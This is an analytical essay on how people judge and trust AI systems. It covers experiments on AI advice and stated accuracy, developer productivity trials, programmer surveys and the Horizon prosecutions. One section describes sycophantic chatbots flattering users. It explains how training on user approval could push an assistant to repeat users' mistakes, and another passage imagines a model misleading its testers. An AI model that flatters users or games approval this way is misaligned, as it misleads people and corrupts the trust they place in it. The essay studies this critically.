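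### Self-diagnosis and the sound of the voice

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues studied people with less expertise. Their 81 participants, mostly under 35, read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation scripted to confirm their choice in half of the cases and contradict it in the rest. Afterwards they chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

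| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The high rate of switching suggests that people often deferred to the AI. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that deference can't be the whole explanation, because someone who only deferred would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gained after agreement. Instead, confidence rose substantially after agreement and barely changed after contradiction, which they take as evidence of confirmation bias.

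That argument has a gap, because people who switched were rating their confidence in a different diagnosis. Suppose someone gives her preferred diagnosis a 50 per cent chance and the other two 25 per cent each. She believes the AI picks the right diagnosis 60 per cent of the time and each wrong one 20 per cent of the time. If it agrees with her, her confidence rises to 75 per cent by Bayes' rule. If it names another diagnosis, that diagnosis becomes the most likely, at 50 per cent, so she switches to it and reports the same confidence as before. Her reported confidence therefore rises after agreement and stays the same after disagreement, even though she treated the advice impartially.

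The participants who kept their diagnosis despite being contradicted are a better test. They lost only 0.36 points of confidence on average, much less than the 0.96 points that people gained after agreement, which fits confirmation bias. However, these participants were probably the ones who trusted the AI least, so we would expect it to affect their confidence less. Measuring each person's trust in the AI before the advice would help to separate these explanations.

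Participants heard half of the recommendations in an expressive voice with breaths and hesitations, and the other half in a flat, mechanical one. They rated the expressive voice as warmer, more human and more trustworthy, but the researchers detected no effect of the voice on diagnoses, confidence or decision time. Any effect on confidence or time was probably too small to matter in practice. The estimate for changes of diagnosis is very imprecise, because participants changed their diagnosis only four times after a recommendation agreed with it. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial, so a real human voice might have a different effect.

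### Sycophancy and training on approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues studied people who received AI advice about conflicts with others, including conflicts from their own lives. Sycophantic advice made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated it as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political topics with chatbots that supported or challenged their views. People regarded the supportive chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

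Personal quarrels and political questions often have no agreed right answer, so these experiments can't show directly that people prefer a less accurate system. They do show that agreement can increase trust when people have little else to judge by. Flattering content may have a similar effect. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would do as investors. On a seven-point scale, people who got unfavourable predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid than people who got favourable ones rated theirs. The researchers found no sign that this difference depended on whether the prediction supposedly came from AI, astrology or a personality test.

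Training on users' approval could strengthen this kind of trust while making it less deserved. If the bookkeeper approved every answer that matched her own, a perfect assistant would win her approval on 14 of the 20 questions and assistant A on all 20. A developer who trained the perfect assistant on her ratings would therefore push it towards A. If it came to match A, its accuracy would fall from 100 to 70 per cent, and her estimate of its accuracy would rise from 70 to 100 per cent.

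Real training need not go that far, because some users check answers before rating them and developers can also train on questions with known answers. Combining many users' ratings helps when their errors differ, but an assistant could still gain approval by repeating a mistake that most users make.

Sycophancy also makes agreement less informative, because the assistant's answer then depends partly on the user's view. If the bookkeeper asks, "This is deductible, isn't it?", a sycophantic assistant may say yes because of how she put the question. She can partly avoid this by asking before she reveals her own view. She can also ask again in a new conversation, this time suggesting that the expense is not deductible. If the assistant agrees with her both times, its agreement is no evidence for either answer.

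## Experiments on telling people how accurate a system is

With a published test score, people might not have to learn a system's accuracy by experience or guess it from how often the system agrees with them. The score helps only if it changes how they act. Researchers have mostly studied this with a single number, the percentage of answers a system gets right.

### A score of 50 per cent

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by paid online workers. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Participants who worked alone got 51.1 per cent right, while a simple machine-learning model got 87 per cent.

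Participants who saw the model's prediction beside each review, but no accuracy figure, got 61.9 per cent right. Those who also read that the model was 87 per cent accurate got 74.6 per cent right. Lai and Tan then showed other groups the same predictions with false accuracy figures of 70, 60 or 50 per cent. Reliance (the share of predictions that people followed, which Lai and Tan call trust) fell only slightly as the stated accuracy fell. Even people who read that the model was 50 per cent accurate followed it significantly more often than people who saw no figure.

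Half of the reviews in the collection were fake, so a model with 50 per cent accuracy would do no better than a coin flip. Participants who believed the figure had no reason to prefer the model's answer to their own. They also had little reason to avoid it, since they would lose nothing by following it if they were guessing themselves. That could explain why participants followed the model at all, but not why they followed it more than people who were given no figure.

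People may take any accuracy figure as a sign that somebody has tested the model, and find this reassuring whatever the figure is. Another of Lai and Tan's results fits this explanation. When they highlighted random words in each review, as if those words explained the prediction, people followed 73.4 per cent of the predictions, significantly more than people who saw only the predictions. The extra sentence about accuracy beside each review may also have simply drawn attention to the prediction.

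Different wording removed most of the effect. Some participants read that the model's accuracy was about 50 per cent, "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". They relied on the model about 10 per cent less than people who read only the percentage, and Lai and Tan could not distinguish their reliance from that of people who had no figure. Earlier research had also found that people handle such frequencies better than percentages. But these participants read both the percentage and the frequency, so any explanation of the figure might have helped as much.

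Even with the clearer wording, people didn't treat the model as worthless. If people who saw no accuracy figure followed right and wrong predictions equally often, their score of 61.9 per cent means about two thirds of their answers matched the model's. Someone who ignored the model would match it about half the time. People who read "5 out of 10" also seem to have matched it about two thirds of the time.

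This means that publishing a poor score could increase reliance compared with publishing nothing. A developer who compared people shown a good score with people shown a poor one would find that the second group relied on the system less, and might conclude that the poor score had worked as a warning. To check this, the developer would also need a group shown no score.

### What people assume without a score

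Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, included such a group in a larger experiment. Their 1,994 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again, the task that Lu and Yin later used to study agreement. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent accurate on a large set of earlier cases. These figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built a separate model for each figure and chosen 40 cases on which all the models made the same predictions.

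In the first 20 cases, people told that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate followed it more than the other groups did. People told 60 per cent, 70 per cent or nothing behaved much alike. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) later summarised the results, reporting that final answers agreed with the model in about 75 per cent of cases without a stated figure and in only about 80 per cent with the highest figures.

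He and colleagues found something similar in an experiment in which 281 people decided whether to approve loans. Reading that the system was 75 per cent accurate had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it. Perhaps people who aren't given a figure assume that a system is moderately good, so a moderate figure gives them no reason to rely on it more or less.

A score of 50 per cent increased reliance in the hotel experiment, when on this account it should have reduced it. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Most people have opinions about who will want a second date and can weigh a model's advice against them. Hardly anyone can spot a fake hotel review, so participants may have been quicker to trust any sign that the model was competent.

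### A score against twenty cases

After the first 20 cases, Yin and colleagues showed everyone two more numbers, the participant's own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80 per cent. The accuracy figure from the instructions then mattered much less. The table gives the share of the variation between participants that this figure accounted for:

| Measure | First 20 cases | Last 20 cases |
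|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The shares fell to about a fifth. They are shares of squared differences, so the gaps between the groups shrank less, by roughly half if the overall spread stayed the same. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference in either half.

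Two further experiments tested whether experience with a model could cancel the effect of its stated accuracy altogether. In one, 757 people read that the model was either 60 or 90 per cent accurate. When it then got 55 per cent of the first 20 cases right, Yin and colleagues could no longer detect any effect of the stated figure, but when it got all 20 right, people who had read 90 per cent still followed it more. In the other, 1,042 people read a figure of either 50 or 90 per cent, and this wider gap still affected how much they relied on the model after they had seen it do badly. Experience affected reliance whichever figure people had read.

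Whether people should have given so much weight to 20 cases depends on how far the model's accuracy on those cases fell below the stated figure. Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 cases. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13 per cent of the time, so a result of 80 per cent is no reason to doubt the 90 per cent figure. Adding 16 right answers out of 20 to 450 out of 500 gives 466 out of 520, or 89.6 per cent. But the same model would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 tries, so someone who sees that result should suspect that the original test doesn't apply to her cases. Participants knew only that the test set was "large", so they could not do this calculation exactly, but those who saw 80 per cent probably gave their own brief experience too much weight.

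Unexpectedly, people who had read that the model was 95 per cent accurate, and then saw it score 80 per cent, agreed with it more afterwards. Yin and colleagues think that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, so almost everyone learned that it had done better than they had. Feedback can therefore lower a person's estimate of a system but increase her reliance on it, if it lowers her estimate of herself by more.

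The exception was people who had read that the system was 90 per cent accurate and then saw it score 55 per cent. They did not clearly increase their reliance on it, even if they had scored below 55 per cent themselves. Perhaps a score so far below the stated accuracy makes people doubt everything else about the system.

### Remembering a score and using it

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, July 2026) checked what people remembered as well as what they did. Each of their 377 participants saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that the person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. About half knew nothing about the AI. The others read that it was right about 76 per cent of the time and better than most humans, and every recommendation came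 with a reminder of the AI's accuracy for each age group.

At the end, people who had read these figures estimated the AI's overall accuracy with an average error of 13.8 percentage points, compared with 18.4 for the rest. But they revised their estimates of people's ages much as the others did, and their final answers were no more accurate. Across both groups, people left their estimate unchanged 78.6 per cent of the time.

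Participants seem to have changed their estimates too little after seeing the AI's answer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that a person is over 21, and the AI then says "More likely Over 21". If the AI's errors were unrelated to hers, Bayes' rule would raise her estimate to about 69 per cent, an increase of about 24 points. Participants who started between 40 and 50 per cent moved up by only about 8 points on average. The right change is smaller than 24 points, because a photo that misleads a person may also mislead the AI, but the AI was more accurate than 98 per cent of participants were without its help.

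The figures may have had little effect because people already had a roughly correct idea of the AI's accuracy. Those given no information guessed that it was right 67 per cent of the time, and the true value was 76 per cent. The figures were also hard to use. Participants read that the AI correctly classified about 70 per cent of the people who were under 21, but a user needs to know how often an "Under 21" answer is right. For these photographs, that answer was right 80 per cent of the time, but participants who had the figures estimated 62 per cent on average. They could not have worked out the correct value, because nobody had told them that half of the people were under 21.

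He and colleagues tried to make the loan system's 75 per cent accuracy easier to grasp by comparing it to the punctuality of French trains, the reliability of a weather forecast or the effectiveness of a vaccine. People who knew the comparison well found it more useful and felt that they understood the system better, but the study did not measure whether they actually did. A vivid comparison can create that feeling without much understanding. The comparisons also did not help people use the system better. The group that read them got 48 per cent of the loan decisions right, compared with 55 per cent for the group that read the bare figure.

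The same participants averaged 52 per cent correct, but could have got 70 per cent by always following the system, which was right in seven of the ten cases. He and colleagues suspect that people overrated their own ability, so they could accept the figure of 75 per cent and still think they knew better. Their experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits Yin's finding that participants relied more on the system once they had seen their own scores.

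People can understand accuracy scores and still rely equally on a system that is right 70 per cent of the time and one that is right 95 per cent of the time. If both systems are more accurate than the people using them, and those people can't spot the wrong answers, they do best by always following whichever system they have.

### Scores for single answers

People also can't tell from an overall score which answers to reject. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from census data whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 32 cases, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. People who worked alone got 78.0 per cent right. People got 79.0 per cent with the AI's answers, and 79.6 per cent when they also knew that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A group that saw the AI's confidence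 in each answer got 82.5 per cent, and one that saw its accuracy for similar people got 81.5 per cent.

Only the two groups with information about individual cases clearly did better than people who worked alone, so the averages don't support Behzad and colleagues' conclusion that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions. The small gain from the overall performance figure could easily be chance. Even the two clearer results are less certain than they appear, because the researchers recruited the people who worked alone in a separate batch and assigned only the others at random.

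The overall figure raised the odds that people would follow the AI by about 31 per cent, but they had almost nothing to gain from following it, since accepting every answer would have given a score of 80 per cent and people got 78 per cent unaided. Information about single answers is more useful because people can follow the AI where it is strong and rely on themselves elsewhere, but it can also mislead them. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the cases so that this information was too favourable for about half of the AI's errors, and in those cases the people who had it were more likely to follow the wrong answer.

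### Certificates and warnings

A certificate shows only that a system passed a test, without giving a score. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. Some had a robo-advisor, a program that invests on a customer's behalf, and were told nothing about its quality. Others were told that a reliable agency had certified the robo-advisor's processes as unbiased, or that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their preferences into account. Another group had a certified human adviser.

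The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on people's trust or on how much they invested. Learning whether their investment had succeeded or failed then made a substantial difference to their trust, though this was weaker evidence, since even an excellent adviser sometimes loses money. The proof was strong evidence that the adviser respected a customer's wish for low risk, but it didn't show that the adviser would pick good investments. It may have failed to increase trust because participants cared mainly about returns.

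*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites two other studies of labels, one in which they increased trust in AI and one, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no increase. Tausch and colleagues mention a possible explanation, that labels raise trust only when trust is below a certain level. If people already assume that an unlabelled system is fairly good, a label may add little to their trust.

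These experiments tested signs of quality, so they can't show how people respond to a failure. It is hard to find experiments in which people read a model card (a developer's summary of a model's data and test results) or a published safety test, especially one that reports bad results. So there is little direct evidence on whether bad safety results lower trust.

The closest evidence comes from research on warnings about flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another saw the same warning with a note that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The rest saw either no banner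 or a plain notice that the chatbot was AI.

The plain notice had no detectable effect. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance, by 0.11. Neither clearly made people less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

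That conclusion is too strong for one of the two outcomes, people's belief that they were in the right. The warnings lowered this belief by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than they lowered performance trust. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a fall of 0.19 or 0.20, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 or more would matter. They ruled out an improvement of that size only for the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair the relationship. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot that challenged its users, so it can't show how much influence there was to remove.

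A warning that a chatbot flatters people might fail even with those who believe it. The warning applies to people who are in the wrong, and someone in the middle of a quarrel usually thinks she is in the right. She can believe the warning and still conclude that the chatbot is correct in her case.

### From accuracy to honesty and safety

Results about honesty or safety are probably harder to act on than accuracy scores. If a bookkeeper is right 80 per cent of the time and an AI tax assistant is right 70 per cent of the time, she knows whose answer to prefer. But if she reads that a model misled its testers in 3 per cent of trials, she would need to know what the testers asked it to do, whether her own work resembles those trials, and how much harm a misleading answer would cause. Knowing their own accuracy helped Yin's participants interpret the model's score, but knowing hers would not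 help the bookkeeper answer these questions.

People might react more strongly to dishonesty than to ordinary error, because a model that hides its mistakes gives them reason to doubt it on every subject. The warnings about flattery lowered moral trust slightly more than performance trust, but the difference is too small to draw conclusions from.

Personal experience is also a worse guide to safety than to accuracy. A user who checks 20 answers from a model that is right 55 per cent of the time will usually notice the problem. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 1,000, she has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong in her first 20. She learns almost nothing about the risk from those conversations, but if she gives them as much weight as Yin's participants gave to 20 speed dates, she will come to doubt an accurate warning.

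## Field trials and surveys of people who use AI at work

Most participants in the experiments so far used an unfamiliar AI for one short session. People who use AI at work have months to find out what it does for them, and usually a reason to care. To see whether they do, researchers have to measure how much the AI helps as well as ask people what they think.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

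In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a trial they ran for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers had worked on their project for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

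The developers completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. For the AI tasks they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were among the best available between February and June 2025.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. Outside experts predicted even larger savings than the developers had, although they had read a detailed description of the trial. Economists predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

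The size of the slowdown is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent), but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from a 20 per cent saving. The result also dates from early 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to other settings, and think the same tools could have greatly sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The developers' optimism had some basis. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server as fast as they could, some with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. Becker and colleagues put the speed-up at 56 per cent, but point out that the task was very basic and probably resembled much of the model's training data. Someone who had read such results could reasonably expect AI to help but still be wrong about a project with a million lines of code.

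### Why the work did not correct the belief

The measured times came from the developers' own records. Their combined records contradicted what they believed, but no single developer could easily have seen this.

Developers did each task only once, with AI or without it. Someone who spends two hours fixing a bug with AI never learns that she would have fixed it in an hour and forty minutes alone. She could compare her AI tasks with her other tasks, but the average developer in the trial had only about eight tasks with AI and seven without. If the length of her tasks typically varies by a factor of two in either direction, chance will often shift that comparison by 30 or 40 per cent, which is enough to hide a 19 per cent slowdown or make it look like a speedup. Across all 246 tasks, the typical chance error falls to about 9 per cent.

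She could also compare each task's actual time with her forecast. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But programming tasks overrun for many reasons, so she couldn't tell from an overrun whether AI had caused it.

People may also judge time by effort. Becker and colleagues analysed 84 hours of screen recordings and found that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Easier work may well feel shorter, but the trial did not test this, and Becker and colleagues list trading speed for ease among the factors whose effect is unclear.

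The developers' estimate of the time AI saved them fell only from 24 to 20 per cent, although their tasks had actually taken 19 per cent longer with AI. Calling this evidence-resistant trust would be harsh, because each developer had only about 15 tasks of very different lengths to judge from. A careful developer would have said at the end that she couldn't tell whether AI had saved her time.

Not knowing how long a task would have taken without AI is a harder problem than selective feedback about errors. A bookkeeper who misses her AI assistant's mistakes can ask an accountant to check its answers, but no expert can tell from finished code how long it would have taken to write without AI.

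### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Fifty-seven developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less for the new ones (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

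METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

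Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take equally long by hand. AI would save 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 60 per cent on the other four, an average saving of 30 per cent. If she submits only the first six to the trial, the measured saving will be 10 per cent. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

That argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with most. If AI would save the developer in the example only 10 per cent on the other four tasks as well, the trial's figure is right and her belief is wrong. The first trial can't show whether she is more likely to be right or wrong. Its developers misjudged AI's average effect, but someone can do that and still know which tasks a tool helps with most.

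In either case, the developers trusted AI enough to stop doing certain tasks without it, so neither they nor METR could see how long those tasks would have taken by hand. This makes it difficult to test whether their trust is well placed.

Partly from conversations with participants, METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, though it acknowledges that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. It is considering other trial designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and a return to fixed tasks chosen by the researchers. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding back tasks they dread, but would be less like their real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, though even fewer enthusiasts would then agree to take part.

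Other studies often measure AI's effect on work or record people's beliefs about that effect, but not both. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) summarises trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which 4,867 developers either did or did not get access to GitHub Copilot. Those who used it completed about 26 per cent more tasks a week. This figure doesn't show what the developers believed, and it may overstate their output, since Becker and colleagues note that developers with AI may split the same work into more pieces.

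JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers, and 76 per cent of those who regularly used AI said that they coded faster with it, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). They may be right, but METR's first group also thought they were faster, so such answers are weak evidence of how much time anyone saves.

### Trust and use in surveys

Surveys of trust in AI record what people believe about a system's accuracy but don't measure the accuracy itself. They can therefore show whether trust rises and falls with use, but not whether it is too high or too low.

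The longest series of surveys on AI among programmers comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives 49,009 responses for the 2025 survey, which ran from 29 May to 23 June. The 2026 survey ran from 23 June to 5 August and had 30,903 responses. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents may not represent developers in general, because they choose to take part and mostly find the survey through Stack Overflow's own website, blog or mailing list.

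| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Favourable view of using them | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Unfavourable view | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% | Question changed |

Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) gives the figures for use and opinion in 2024 and 2025, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports the fall in trust. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2 per cent of developers did not use AI tools in 2026.

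Use of AI tools seems to have risen by 17 points between 2024 and 2025 while trust in them fell by 10, though this comparison assumes that the same kinds of people answered in both years. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 16 per cent of respondents neither used AI tools nor planned to. Most of these non-users must still have answered the question about trust, because nearly as many people answered it as answered the one about use (33,244 and 33,662).

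If the 2024 figures came only from people who used AI or planned to, much of the change could be due to the difference in who was counted. If nobody in the 16 per cent trusted AI or viewed it favourably, then among everyone else in 2025 trust would be 39 per cent instead of 33, and favourable views 71 per cent instead of 60, almost the same as the year before. Stack Overflow also says it added a neutral answer in 2025, which would lower the share who trust AI even if nobody's opinion changed. The series is therefore good evidence that trust did not rise along with use, but it does not reliably show that trust fell by a quarter.

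People who use AI more also tend to trust it more. In the 2026 survey, 71 per cent of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 62 per cent of all respondents. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a smaller survey in which 47 per cent of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38 per cent of daily users. People may use AI more because they trust it, or come to trust it by using it. Those who find it unreliable may also stop using it, as in the hot stove effect.

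The 2026 survey appears to show an enormous recovery. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) sets 87 per cent of respondents with "some level of trust" against 31 per cent the year before. But the answers on offer had changed. In 2025, people could say that they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI output, either somewhat or highly. In 2026, 14,304 people chose from these answers:

| Trust in output from AI tools or agents | Share |
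|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87 per cent includes everyone who chose an answer beginning "I trust it". A developer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could choose the first of these answers in 2026 without having changed her mind, since even a sceptic can trust code she has checked. Stack Overflow measured opinions of AI in a more similar way in both years, and those opinions barely changed.

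### Why people use tools they say they distrust

One explanation is that people use AI where they can check its work, which can be sensible even if the AI is usually wrong. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code by hand, and the AI's version is usable 40 per cent of the time. If asking for it and checking it takes 5 minutes, she needs 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 23 minutes on average, so the AI saves her time. If asking and checking takes 15 minutes, she needs 33 minutes on average and would be faster without it. METR's first group accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions but still believed that it made them faster. They could have known how often it was wrong but underestimated how long it took to deal with its errors.

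The tasks for which developers use AI fit this explanation. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61 per cent to find and fix bugs, but only 20 per cent to run or repair live systems. Familiar work is the easiest to check, but it may not be where AI helps most. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew better, although Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about such subgroups.

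Some developers, however, don't always check AI-generated code, even though they don't fully trust it. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code and so has a commercial interest in the findings, surveyed more than 1,100 developers, some of them from its own user community (*Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*). The Japanese technology site @IT reports that 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project (*AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」*, 2026). At least 48 per cent therefore neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. Some of them may have had good reason to skip a check, because someone who is almost certain that a small change is correct still doesn't fully trust it.

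Some people surely use AI because their employers require it, but this can't be the whole explanation, because METR's volunteers chose their own tasks on open-source projects and many still refused to work without AI. Some employers also restrict AI use. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 28 per cent of respondents agreed that strict company rules kept them from using AI agents, tools that carry out tasks with little supervision. Pressure to use AI can also come from outside the firm. In Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), a software engineer says that his manager isn't pushing him to use AI but that he fears being left behind. To find out how common such pressure is, researchers would have to ask people whether they would keep using AI if nobody expected them to.

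Another possibility is that questions about trust mostly measure general mood. A developer who worries about her job or dislikes AI companies might say she distrusts AI output, whatever she thinks of the code it writes. Trust and favourable opinion moved similarly between 2024 and 2025, as one would expect if both questions measured mood, but a change in who answered could also explain this.

Some evidence suggests that developers were thinking about the tools themselves. In the 2025 survey, 66 per cent complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 41 per cent of professional developers rated their tools bad or very poor at complex tasks, compared with 29 per cent who rated them good or very good. These complaints are about performance, though a bad mood could affect them too. The 2026 answers suggest that much of the earlier distrust was conditional. When given the option, about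 80 per cent of people said that their trust depended on the task or on whether they could check the result. To answer a general question, they have to average over code they can test in seconds and decisions they can't test at all, and people with the same opinion of AI may do that differently.

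## Case records from courts, regulators and hospitals

Court files, regulators' data and hospital records, unlike surveys, can sometimes show whether people trusted a system too much. This requires someone to go back and compare what an institution believed about the system with what the system did. Such a comparison was made for an accounting system, a feature that steers cars and a model that predicts sepsis, but in each case only after people had relied on the institution's belief for years.

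### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran, in its branches across the United Kingdom. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. It prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. In many of these cases, the sub-postmaster had taken nothing and the software had created the shortfall.

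English law had just become much more favourable to such prosecutions. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor using a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly and that nobody had misused it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and Parliament did so in 1999, with effect from 2000. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

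Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* gives the lawyer Paul Marshall's view that the Commission relied on two false assumptions: that operators can see most computer errors and that they cause most of them. A court that accepted both would naturally suspect a sub-postmaster who could not explain a shortfall. The Post Office had supported the repeal when the Commission consulted on it.

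Presuming that computers are reliable can let in bad evidence, but requiring proof of reliability, as section 69 did, can exclude good evidence. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), an appeal court threw out a drink-driving conviction because the clock on the breath-testing machine was wrong, although nothing suggested that the alcohol reading was inaccurate. The House of Lords restored the conviction.

A defendant can rebut the presumption but needs evidence to do so, and the records of Horizon's faults belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. According to Computer Weekly, BCS, the professional body for computing, told the Ministry that rebuttal is "exceptionally difficult" and that defendants in cases like Horizon struggled to get system logs and error reports. Sub-postmasters saw only their own branches' accounts, and helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had such problems.

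The presumption is also weak evidence against a particular defendant, even if computers usually do work. Suppose Horizon runs in 10,000 branches. In one year its errors create false shortfalls in 50 of them, and dishonest sub-postmasters cause real shortfalls in another 50. Horizon's accounts are right in 99.5 per cent of branches, but prosecutors look only at the 100 branches with a shortfall, and in half of those the software is at fault.

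### How the Post Office kept its belief

In the autumn of 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a Horizon bug that had affected dozens of branches. A note of the meeting warned that the bug might have an impact on court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. That October, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey whose lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from "Horizon bashing".

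Because the Post Office trusted Horizon, it prosecuted people who blamed the software. The defendants could not get the logs, so courts convicted them, and some pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison. The trust was self-confirming because the Post Office could then treat each conviction as further proof that Horizon was sound, although the presumption that it was sound had helped to produce the conviction.

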